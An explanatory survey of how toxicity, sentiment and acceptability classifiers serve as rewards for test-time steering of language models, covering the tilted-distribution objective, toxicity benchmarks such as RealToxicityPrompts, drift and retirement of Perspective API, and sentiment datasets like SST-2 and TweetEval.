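# Toxicity, sentiment and linguistic acceptability as rewards for steering language models at test time

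## What does it mean to steer a language model by a score at test time?

Given an opening such as "The lake", a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and generating text means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. People often want only certain continuations, such as those that are free of insults, cheerful in tone or grammatical. Further training can change the model to make these more probable. Test-time steering, which many papers call inference-time alignment, leaves the original model, called the base model, unchanged and changes how continuations are drawn. A separate program gives each candidate text a score, called its reward, and the procedure favours texts with high rewards.

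Three rewards are often used to test such methods. Each comes from a classifier, here a fairly small neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for each of several labels. A toxicity classifier separates abusive text from the rest, a sentiment classifier sorts text into positive, neutral and negative, and an acceptability classifier estimates whether speakers would judge a sentence well formed. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (Dang, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on all three and on arithmetic problems. *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three in its text experiments, plus a reward for fluency.

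Toxicity, sentiment and acceptability classifiers are attractive as rewards mostly for practical reasons. Other researchers have already trained them and put them online for free, so an experiment needs no new annotation or human judges. The classifiers can score finished text from any model, and many steering procedures use only that score. Switching from toxicity to sentiment then only requires loading a different classifier.

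The classifiers are also fast, though how much that matters depends on the base model and on how compute is counted. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) treats classifier calls as needing less compute and counts only calls to the base model. Lee and colleagues count both kinds of call equally. A method that calls the classifier many times per step looks better when only base-model calls are counted, especially if the base model is small. MDLM, which appears in most of these experiments, has only about 110 million parameters by Lee and colleagues' count, compared with 8 billion for LLaDA.

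In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) object that fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and ties a model to a single reward, so each new goal requires retraining. Steering avoids retraining but requires more computation each time the model is used. When they steered an image generator by carrying four candidates forward together, a run took 8.1 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a single unsteered image. A company that serves millions of texts under one fixed policy might therefore prefer to train once, while steering is easier for someone who wants to compare rewards or change them weekly.

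### The distribution that steering aims at

Maximising reward alone is a bad aim. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model which only maximises expected reward ends up putting all its probability on the best-scoring text, or on a handful of texts if several tie. Their argument holds even if the scorer captures human preferences perfectly, because nobody would want a model that gives the same ideal sentence every time.

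The standard remedy is to charge for departures from the base model. Write p for the base model's distribution, q for a candidate steered distribution and r(x) for the reward of text x. The objective is to choose the q that maximises

E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q means the average over texts drawn from q, and β is a positive constant that sets the price. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p. To compute it, draw a text from q, work out how many times more probable it is under q than under p, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. The result is zero when the two distributions agree. It grows as q concentrates on texts that the base model rarely produces, and becomes infinite if q ever produces a text that the base model never would.

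This problem has an exact solution, and the proof takes only a few lines; *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out compactly. Putting both terms under one average gives

E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p) = −β · E_q[log q(x) − log p(x) − r(x)/β]

The terms after log q(x) amount to subtracting the logarithm of p(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Those products do not sum to one over all texts, so they are not yet probabilities, but dividing each by their total, Z, makes them so:

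q⋆(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting q⋆ back in turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q⋆)

Z depends on the base model and the reward but not on q, so maximizing the objective over q means minimizing the divergence between q and q⋆. This divergence reaches its minimum of zero when q equals q⋆, so q⋆ is the optimum. It is called the tilted distribution because it multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The steering strength is 1/β, which some papers write as λ. A small β gives a strong tilt because it puts only a weak penalty on departing from the base model.

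Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the common method for training chatbots on human feedback, also has q⋆ as its target. Retraining looks for new weights whose distribution is close to q⋆, while test-time methods keep the old weights and try to sample from q⋆. Choosing the target and reaching it are separate problems, so a steered model may disappoint either because the sampler never got near q⋆ or because q⋆ was not what anybody wanted. High classifier scores help to rule out the first explanation but are little help in judging the second.

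### A case with three texts

Suppose only three continuations are possible, and a classifier gives each a probability of being non-toxic. That probability is the reward, and β is 0.2.

| Continuation | Base probability | Non-toxicity score | Base probability × exp(score/0.2) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 54.01 | 0.934 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.65 | 0.063 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.003 |

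The weights in the fourth column add up to Z, about 57.8, and dividing each weight by Z gives the last column. Steering lowers the probability of continuation C from 10% under the base model to about 0.3%, and raises the average score from 0.70 to 0.87.

The example also shows how the penalty affects the objective. The tilted distribution has a divergence of about 0.305 from the base model, so its objective is 0.872 − 0.2 × 0.305, or 0.811. The unchanged base model scores 0.700. Always producing A gives the highest reward, 0.9, but raises the divergence to 0.511, so the objective is only 0.798. With β at 1 the tilt is mild, and A, B and C get probabilities of about 0.71, 0.24 and 0.05. With β at 0.05, A gets more than 99.9%, and the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe is nearly complete.

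Singhal and colleagues measured this trade-off on images. With one image model, the score for following the prompt rose from 0.441 without steering to 0.491 at strength 2 and 0.526 at strength 10, while a measure of variety among four images fell from 0.316 to 0.224 and then to 0.105. Some of that loss occurs because the sampler copies promising candidates and drops others, and independent draws from the tilted distribution would avoid that part.

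The tilt only multiplies the base model's probabilities, so a text with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability however high its reward. In practice, a sampler with a finite budget will also miss texts that are very rare under the base model.

### From a classifier's output to a reward

A classifier computes a raw score for each label and rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Sentiment has three labels, and a researcher who wants cheerful text uses the probability of "positive" as the reward. For toxicity, the researcher must also choose whether to reward toxic or non-toxic text. Several of these papers steer towards toxic text because it is rare in ordinary output and because developers want to know what a model can be made to produce. Lee and colleagues do this in their main experiments, but use the probability of the non-toxic label in a separate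 test of detoxification.

Lee and colleagues use the class probability itself as the reward, while Yadala Chanchu and colleagues use its logarithm. Because of this difference, a steering strength of 10, which both use, means quite different things in the two papers.

The logarithm is easier to interpret. If r(x) is the log of the probability that x belongs to the class, then at strength 1 the exponential undoes the logarithm, and the tilted distribution is p(x) times the class probability, divided by Z. Korbak and colleagues show that this is Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the class probability as the likelihood. The result is the distribution of the base model's texts given that they belong to the class, and Z is the probability that a random text from the base model belongs to it. In the toy case, Z is 0.70, and A, B and C get probabilities of 0.771, 0.214 and 0.014.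 This interpretation assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate for the base model's texts, which they may not be, because the classifier was trained on text written by people.

At strength 10, the class probability is raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges all had to accept the text, each with the classifier's probability of doing so. A's share rises to 0.9986, and C's falls to less than one in ten billion. This goes well beyond conditioning on the class, because it favours texts to which the classifier assigns a probability near 1 over texts that merely belong to the class.

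Using a class probability as the reward has nearly the same effect as using its logarithm when texts already score high, but the effects differ greatly when scores are low. At strength 10, moving from a probability of 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies a text's weight by about 2.5 with the plain probability and about 2.6 with the logarithm. Moving from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the weight by only 9% with the plain probability but multiplies it by ten billion with the logarithm. For a property as rare as toxicity, where almost every early draft scores near zero, the logarithm lets small improvements guide the sampler. It also makes the sampler sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which may be little more than noise. A strength of 10 in one paper therefore can't be compared with a strength of 10 in another without knowing which reward each paper uses.

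A rule with no exceptions fits the same scheme, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. The factor is 0 for texts that contain a curse word and 1 for all others, so the permitted texts keep their relative probabilities. One can sample from that distribution by generating texts and discarding any that contain a curse word.

### Finished and unfinished texts

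Best-of-n, the simplest way to use a graded reward, also scores only complete texts. It generates n texts independently and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the toy case, best-of-3 returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.936, 0.063 and 0.001, almost the same as the tilted distribution at β = 0.2, so n acts as a kind of steering strength. The method works with any model and any scorer, but it wastes many samples when the desired texts are rare. Singhal and colleagues found that, without steering, MDLM produced text that their classifier labeled toxic about 0.3% of the time. At that rate, it would take about 230 samples to have an even chance of getting at least one toxic text.

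Methods that use less compute intervene during generation, and what they can do depends on how the base model generates text. Most language models work from left to right, picking one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time based on everything before it. A masked diffusion language model is trained to restore tokens hidden at random in texts. To generate, it starts from a row of blanks and fills in a few at a time, in any order, using the whole row as context. Lee and colleagues run one such model, LLaDA, on 128 blanks for 64 steps, filling two per step. In the basic version, the model can't change a token once it has placed it, so it can't correct early mistakes.

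Either way, the steering procedure has to judge something incomplete, and the classifiers expect complete text. "You are an absolute" could end in "delight" or in an insult. A half-sentence may look ungrammatical only because it stops. What matters is where the fragment is likely to lead, and for a given β there is an exact answer. The ideal value of a partial text s is

V(s) = β · log E[exp(r(x)/β) | s]

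where the average runs over all the ways in which the base model might complete s. Both Dang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues build on this formula.

A fragment's value can exceed its average final reward because later steering can favour the better endings. Suppose that one fragment always leads to a score of 0.5, and another leads to 0.9 half the time and to 0.1 otherwise. Both average 0.5, but at β = 0.2 the first has a value of 0.5 and the second a value of 0.765. The value approaches the average reward as β grows and the best reachable reward as β shrinks.

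Steering would be straightforward if the values V were known exactly. Dang and colleagues derive a rule that multiplies the base model's probability of each step from s to s′ by exp((V(s′) − V(s))/β). Over a whole generation, the intermediate values cancel and leave exp(r(x)/β)/Z, which is the tilt that q⋆ requires. The value of the empty text is β · log Z, or 0.811 in the toy case.

V can't be computed exactly for real texts. With 20 tokens missing and a vocabulary of 50,000, the average runs over about 10⁹⁴ completions, so every practical method estimates it. Singhal and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One can score the model's current best guess at the finished text, score several sampled guesses and average the exponentiated rewards, or train a separate network to predict the outcome. Guessing takes little extra compute with masked diffusion models, because they already predict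 every remaining blank at each step. These guesses are rough, particularly early on, when most of the text is still blank and the model predicts each missing token independently of the others. Left-to-right models don't predict the whole ending at each step, so they must write one out or rely on a learned predictor.

### Checking the finished text

Papers in this literature most often report the success rate, the share of generated texts that a classifier assigns to the target class. A method could raise this rate by producing gibberish or repeating the same sentence, so most papers also report other measurements.

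Perplexity is a proxy for fluency. A second language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Lower values mean more predictable text. Singhal and colleagues use GPT-2 XL to score text and report a perplexity of 14.1 for GPT-2 Medium and 85.3 for MDLM. Part of that gap may exist because GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 Medium belong to the same model family. When perplexity is the reward, Lee and colleagues steer with the smallest GPT-2 and measure the results with GPT-2 XL.

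Distinct-n measures variety as the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number. "The cat saw the cat" has five words, three of them different, so its distinct-1 is 0.6. It has four word pairs, three of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.75. Common words recur as a text gets longer, which lowers the score and makes comparisons between papers risky. For MDLM, Singhal and colleagues report a distinct-1 of about 0.57 on 50-token texts, and Yadala Chanchu and colleagues report 0.26 to 0.29 on 100-token texts.

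The last check is a held-out classifier, trained separately for the same property and not used for steering. It guards against texts that score high on the steering classifier without having much of the property. In the strongest toxicity run that Singhal and colleagues report for MDLM, the steering classifier labeled 64.7% of the texts toxic and the held-out classifier 51.7%. On unsteered text, the held-out classifier labeled more texts toxic than the steering classifier did, 1.9% against 0.3%, so its lower figure on steered text isn't simply due to a higher threshold for calling text toxic. Some of the increase from steering registers only with the steering classifier.

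## How is toxicity measured, and by whose standard?

Two toxicity classifiers can score the same text differently because they were trained on labels from different people, who may have been asked different questions. Most of the classifiers in steering research use labels that come, directly or through other datasets, from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that wanted to help websites moderate comments. Researchers only later began using those labels to grade language models.

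### From comment moderation to a score

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, studied how common personal attacks were among 63 million comments on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. They paid crowd workers to judge about 116,000 of the comments, with at least ten people judging each one, and trained a classifier on the answers to label the rest. In a random sample, a majority of the judges saw an attack in only 0.9% of comments. To get enough examples, the team added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, where the share was 16.9%.

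To improve agreement among the workers, the researchers tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. They also tested the workers on comments with predetermined answers and removed the roughly 2% who got fewer than 70% right. Agreement was still only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Other crowdsourced studies of online abuse had found similar levels.

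When workers disagree this much, the training label depends on how their answers are combined. If six of ten workers call a comment an attack, a majority vote labels it 1, the same as a comment that all ten call an attack, while using the share labels it 0.6. Wulczyn and colleagues found that classifiers trained on shares did better, even at predicting the majority label. The score from a classifier trained on shares predicts what fraction of people would call the comment an attack, while the score from one trained on majority votes predicts how likely it is that most of them would.

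Jigsaw turned this line of work into Perspective API, an online service launched in 2017. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's team and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw trained the main toxicity model on comments from Wikipedia and elsewhere, which crowd workers rated on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic" without seeing the surrounding conversation. Jigsaw advised websites against using the scores to moderate comments without human review.

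Jigsaw publicly defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people ...". The instructions given to crowd workers, which Rieder and Skop quote, cover comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that the public definition requires both conditions, while the instructions require only one. A rude joke that is unlikely to make anyone leave would therefore count as toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition, as would a polite sales pitch that is likely to make people leave.

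People who used the scores also described them in different ways. *GLaM* (2021), the paper on Google's language model of that name, defines toxicity with the words "or otherwise likely", which is closer to the workers' instructions than to the public definition. Hartmann and colleagues doubt that toxicity is linked to people leaving a discussion. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on their social media feeds when toxic posts were removed, which suggests that those posts had been holding some readers' attention.

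A toxicity score measures how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic, not how severe the comment is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can outscore a vicious one that many readers miss. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) treats the score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it, which means adjusting scores so that about 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, which is not true of ordinary forums.

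Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated on the half-toxic set. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones. In a forum where 1% of comments are toxic, the odds that a comment is toxic are 1 to 99 before scoring and 9 to 99 after a score of 0.9, which is a probability of about 8%. The order of the comments stays the same, so the score can still pick out the worst ones, but a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 does not correspond to the same probability of toxicity in every collection of text.

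### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to measure how often language models produce toxic text when they continue ordinary sentences from the web. They took the sentences from a large collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare there, so they scored the sentences with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They then cut each sentence in half and scored the halves separately. The first half, which averaged about 12 tokens, became the prompt.

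By design, half of the full sentences scored above 0.5, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did, and 77,000 did not. Toxicity was usually in only one half of a sentence. At least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must therefore be openings of sentences that Perspective rated toxic as a whole. These prompts are harmless by themselves, but they are far from a random sample of harmless openings, and a model that continues them as the original writers did will often produce toxic text.

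The first tests covered GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL, which was run in two modes, one for web text and one for Wikipedia. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. With non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the prompts, and the other models did so for 44% to 60%. With toxic prompts, the range across all models was 82% to 90%. The Wikipedia mode of CTRL was clearly less toxic than the others without a prompt, but most of that advantage disappeared when it continued sentences from the web.

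Gehman and colleagues also tried five ways of detoxifying GPT-2, all of which reduced its toxicity without eliminating it. For 327 prompts, every model in the study produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Some of those prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or an unfinished stock phrase such as "full of". These results describe models from 2018 to 2020, but the prompts and the scoring method stayed in use after newer models replaced them.

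The study also includes a small check of Perspective itself. Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time. On 100 texts by GPT-2, agreement was 80%, and the correlation between their judgements and Perspective's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. With samples this small, the drop in agreement could be due to chance, but the fall in correlation is less likely to be. Perspective was trained on comments written by people, and it seems to have been less accurate on machine-written text, which researchers went on to score with it for years.

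### Worst cases and averages

Gehman and colleagues summarise their results with two metrics that later papers have also used. Both use the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations of each prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of these scores over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts whose highest score is at least 0.5. The two metrics can rank models in opposite orders, as in this invented example with four prompts.

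| Highest score among 25 continuations | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Toxicity probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Model A has the higher expected maximum toxicity because of one very toxic continuation, while model B has the higher toxicity probability because its highest scores on three prompts are just above the cut-off. If a new version of the classifier lowered every score by 0.06, model B's toxicity probability would fall from 0.75 to zero, but its expected maximum toxicity would fall only to 0.38.

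Both numbers also depend heavily on how many continuations the model writes. Suppose each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, independently of the others. The chance of at least one toxic continuation is then 53% with 25 continuations but 14% with five. GPT-3's toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts could therefore come from a model whose continuations are non-toxic more than 95% of the time. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the use. *GLaM* describes even one toxic suggestion in 100 as very problematic for applications.

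A third measure, toxic fraction, is the share of all continuations that score as toxic. It is the closest to the success rate in steering experiments, which also counts individual texts. A rate of 60% toxic texts in a steering paper and a toxicity probability of 0.60 in a detoxification paper describe very different models.

### How the scores drifted

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, often without telling anyone. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and comparing the results with the published scores, which dated from before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. That is a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure. About 10,000 prompts had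 moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored in the top quarter of the scale, only about 5,000 still did.

Many of the changes look like improvements. The older version gave "Are you developing an IoT product" a score of 0.78, and the newer one gave it 0.02. The score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The largest increases were for slurs and inventive compound swear words that the older version had missed. Jigsaw had good reason to fix such errors, and a moderation tool has to change as slang does. But the changes were a problem for research because the tool had no version number that a paper could cite and no way to call an old version.

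The effect appeared in HELM, a public Stanford benchmark that adds new models as they appear. HELM scored each model's text when the model was added, and kept the scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored text of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. Toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank, because a model's rank can change when another model's score does. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd. On expected maximum toxicity, 18 models changed value and 21 changed rank. The least toxic models mostly stayed near the top, so the benchmark could still separate them from the rest, but differences in the middle of the table partly reflected when HELM had scored each model.

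Pozzobon and colleagues list further reasons why HELM's numbers are hard to compare with other work. HELM uses five continuations per prompt and takes Perspective's score for the first section the service picks out, while the original protocol uses the score for the whole text. HELM also counts identical toxic continuations once but still divides by five.

The drift can make a new detoxification method appear to improve on older ones when it doesn't. Researchers often copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers and compute fresh scores only for their own. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a detoxification method that had appeared only months before, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same text. But UDDIA compared less favorably with the older methods than it had before, because their scores had fallen too.

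Mixing old and new scores causes a subtler error. Many papers sort prompts into toxic and non-toxic by their published labels but score the continuations with the current version of the service. Many prompts in the toxic group, such as those about gadgets and arthropods, are harmless by the newer standard. They lead to harmless continuations, which make the model look safer. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, measured toxicity rose, especially for toxic prompts. They advise researchers to release all generated text with the date of scoring, and to rescore every competing method at the same time, which is possible only while the service exists.

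### The end of Perspective

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced, and offers users no direct help moving to another service.

To find out how much research depends on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases and found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter text for training them, and 50 to study online discussion. Another 83 compared it with other classifiers, and 18 critiqued it. One author sorted all the papers by hand. The output of a language model used to check the work matched 97% of the decisions about which papers to include but only 80% of the categories, so the total is more reliable than the breakdown.

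The survey also criticises Perspective for scoring only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 85 English words, without mentioning the limit in its published documentation. A 20-token continuation fits easily within the limit, but Perspective would have missed an insult at the end of a longer text. Researchers also used the toxicity score to measure hate speech and political incivility, among other things. On tweets by members of the US Congress, the score matched human judgements of incivility poorly at every possible cut-off. Hartmann and colleagues concede that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

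Before the closure, the same team scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and released the results. The scoring ran from 22 May to 28 August 2026. Each score is stored with the time of its query because Perspective provides no version number. The archive contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, which readers must get from the original datasets.

The archive preserves only one version of the scale. From January 2027 nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective, so a new steering method can't be added to a table of older results. Researchers can run a new classifier on the archived texts and compare its scores with Perspective's to get a rough conversion. This conversion would be least trustworthy for text unlike anything in the archive, and the output of strong steering may well fall into that category.

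### Classifiers that researchers can download

Most steering experiments did not use Perspective for their reward. A sampler that scores thousands of half-finished texts needs a classifier on the same machine, and the usual choice comes from *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022). *ParaDetox* collected pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one toxic and one harmless. To find toxic sentences to rewrite, it adapted RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, into a toxicity classifier.

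The training data for s-nlp's *roberta_toxicity_classifier* came from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran between 2018 and 2020. According to the classifier's download page, the English parts contain about 2 million examples, and Logacheva and colleagues used half of them. The software company PromptLayer lists the classifier's two outputs as neutral and toxic, and the probability of either can serve as the reward.

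On the test set of the first competition, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.76. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that get flagged. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 comments are toxic. A classifier that flags 110 comments, 80 of them correctly, has an F1 of 0.76. It misses 20 toxic comments and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones. A classifier can make errors like these and still have an excellent AUC, because harmless comments are so numerous that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

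Those errors did little harm in the original project. Logacheva and colleagues kept only sentences that the classifier rated toxic with more than 80% confidence, and the crowd workers who received them could reply that a sentence was not offensive. Other workers then checked the rewritten versions for offences or swear words. A steering experiment uses the classifier without these human checks, and the sampler searches for texts that the classifier scores highly. The classifier's accuracy on a test set of human comments is only a limited guide to how well it scores those texts.

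Because anyone can download the weights, the same text gets the same score every year, which removes the drift that Pozzobon and colleagues found. But the classifier's mistakes also remain, as do the gaps in its 2018 slang. The standard is still largely Jigsaw's, because the classifier learned what counts as toxic from Jigsaw's raters. Jigsaw showed each comment in one of its datasets to between three and ten raters, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports, and a score of 70% is meant to predict that seven in ten people would call the comment toxic.

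Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data from the same three competitions. If a steering paper uses one of these classifiers as the reward and the other as the held-out check, the check is less independent than it seems. Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent.

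Hartmann and colleagues find problems with the other replacements too. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories, but users call it through a name that always points to the latest model, so scores can change without notice, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models with downloadable weights that classify text according to a written policy in their prompt. Whoever writes the policy decides what counts as toxic, so two papers with different policies have measured different things even if they used the same model. According to the survey, no available classifier has both exactly repeatable measurements and a clear definition of what it measures. The ParaDetox classifier's measurements are repeatable, but, like Detoxify, it lacks a clear definition.

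A definition of toxicity that users can change has some merit, because people disagree about what is toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A classifier with one fixed standard gives all of them the same answer, and such standards are also biased against particular dialects and identities. A written policy, if published, at least lets readers see which standard was chosen.

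Some websites are already moving from Perspective to general language models. Staff at Discourse, a forum-software company, recommend the switch on its *Google Perspective API* page and describe the general models as more flexible and cheaper. For research, Hartmann and colleagues accept language models as judges only if researchers disclose the settings and full instructions. They prefer human labels where possible, or a calibrated open classifier reported alongside the language model.

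## How is sentiment measured and used as a target?

In a sentiment test, a language model must continue a prompt with text that makes sense and has a chosen tone, positive or negative. For example, a model steered towards positive text might continue "The potato" with praise for a recipe. A sentiment classifier scores only the tone, so researchers need another way to check whether the continuation fits the prompt.

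Labelled data is plentiful because people who review films and products online usually attach a rating, which can serve as the label. *PREADD* (2023), a paper on steering with short instructions placed before the prompt, uses a public set of 50,000 film reviews from IMDb. Smaller amounts can also be enough. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on positive reviews and another on negative ones, with fewer than 5,000 reviews each, and used the pair to steer a third model. Training took about three minutes per model at the largest size, while the paper's non-toxic model took more than 14 hours.

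Having two poles also makes results easy to interpret, since the same prompt can be used to test steering toward positive or negative sentiment. Most readers would agree on whether a glowing or scathing review is positive, although the datasets exaggerate this agreement by leaving out hard cases. IMDb contains only strongly positive and strongly negative reviews, and the usual version of the other main film-review dataset has no neutral sentences.

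### Film reviews and tweets

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) dataset in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. Its sentences come from the review site Rotten Tomatoes (*Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, 2017). Human raters graded them on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The dataset contains 11,855 sentences and 215,154 phrases (*Language Representation Models for Fine-Grained Sentiment Classification*, 2020).

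The phrases have their own labels, so a classifier trained on them can learn that "not" reverses the "good" in "not good". A classifier that only counts words would treat that "good" as praise. Socher and colleagues' network, which combines phrases into sentences, raised accuracy on the two-way task from 80% to 85.4%.

SST-2, the two-way version, merges the positive grades into one label and the negative grades into another, and drops the neutral sentences. *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) lists 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing, so about 19% of the original sentences are missing. Including the labelled phrases raises the number of training examples to 98,794. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, a small free classifier, labels 91.3% of the validation sentences correctly, compared with 92.7% for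 BERT, a larger model.

Dang and colleagues instead use a tweet classifier from *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), which brings together seven tweet-classification tasks. The sentiment task has three labels (negative, neutral and positive), with 45,389 tweets for training, 2,000 for validation and 11,906 for testing. Barbieri and colleagues continued RoBERTa's general training on 60 million tweets, then trained it on the labelled ones.

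The resulting classifier scored 72.6 on the test tweets. This figure is macro-averaged recall, the percentage of tweets labeled correctly within each class, averaged over the three classes. Random guessing would score about 33 on this measure, compared with 50% accuracy on a two-way task, so the gap between 72.6 and 91.3% is weak evidence about which classifier is better. Averaged over the classes, the tweet classifier still mislabels more than a quarter of tweets, the kind of text it was built for.

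### What a neutral class changes

Suppose a model continues "The lake" in four ways and a three-way classifier gives these invented probabilities. The last column omits the neutral class and rescales the other two to sum to one.

| Continuation | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Positive, without neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is gorgeous in autumn | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| is two miles long | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
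| has a car park on its north side | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| smells of dead fish | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

With three classes, only the first continuation counts as positive, so the success rate is 25%. With two classes, the facts about length and parking also count as positive, so the same four texts have a success rate of 75%. A real two-class classifier would be less consistent, because it is trained without neutral sentences and its label for a plain fact may depend on incidental wording.

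A two-way classifier has to label every neutral text as positive or negative, and neutral text is common enough for this to matter. When Dang and colleagues kept the best of four texts from MDLM, 36.7% of the results were positive, which implies that only about 11% of single texts were positive and the other 89% were neutral or negative.

The neutral class also lets researchers discourage negative text without favoring positive text over neutral text, by rewarding one minus the negative probability. The sentence about the lake's length then scores 0.95 instead of 0.15, so replacing it could raise the reward only slightly.

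### Prompts and success criteria

*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which introduced the steering method PPLM, tested sentiment on very short openings such as "The chicken", "The horse" and "The president of the country". *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models* (2022) reuses them. These openings let the model write about almost anything, so it can produce positive text by choosing a cheerful subject.

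PPLM steered with a classifier trained on SST. Human judges found the intended sentiment in 73.7% of its texts, and a second classifier, trained on IMDb, ranked the competing versions in roughly the same order as the judges did. But both datasets consist of film reviews, so the second classifier may make the same mistakes as the first.

A longer prompt can have the opposite sentiment to the target. *PREADD* tries to continue 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative IMDb reviews with the opposite sentiment. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) uses the same number of reviews and cuts each one after 32 tokens. The BERT classifier used to measure success in *PREADD* was also trained on IMDb, so a method can score well by writing convincing film reviews, which may not help it with other tasks.

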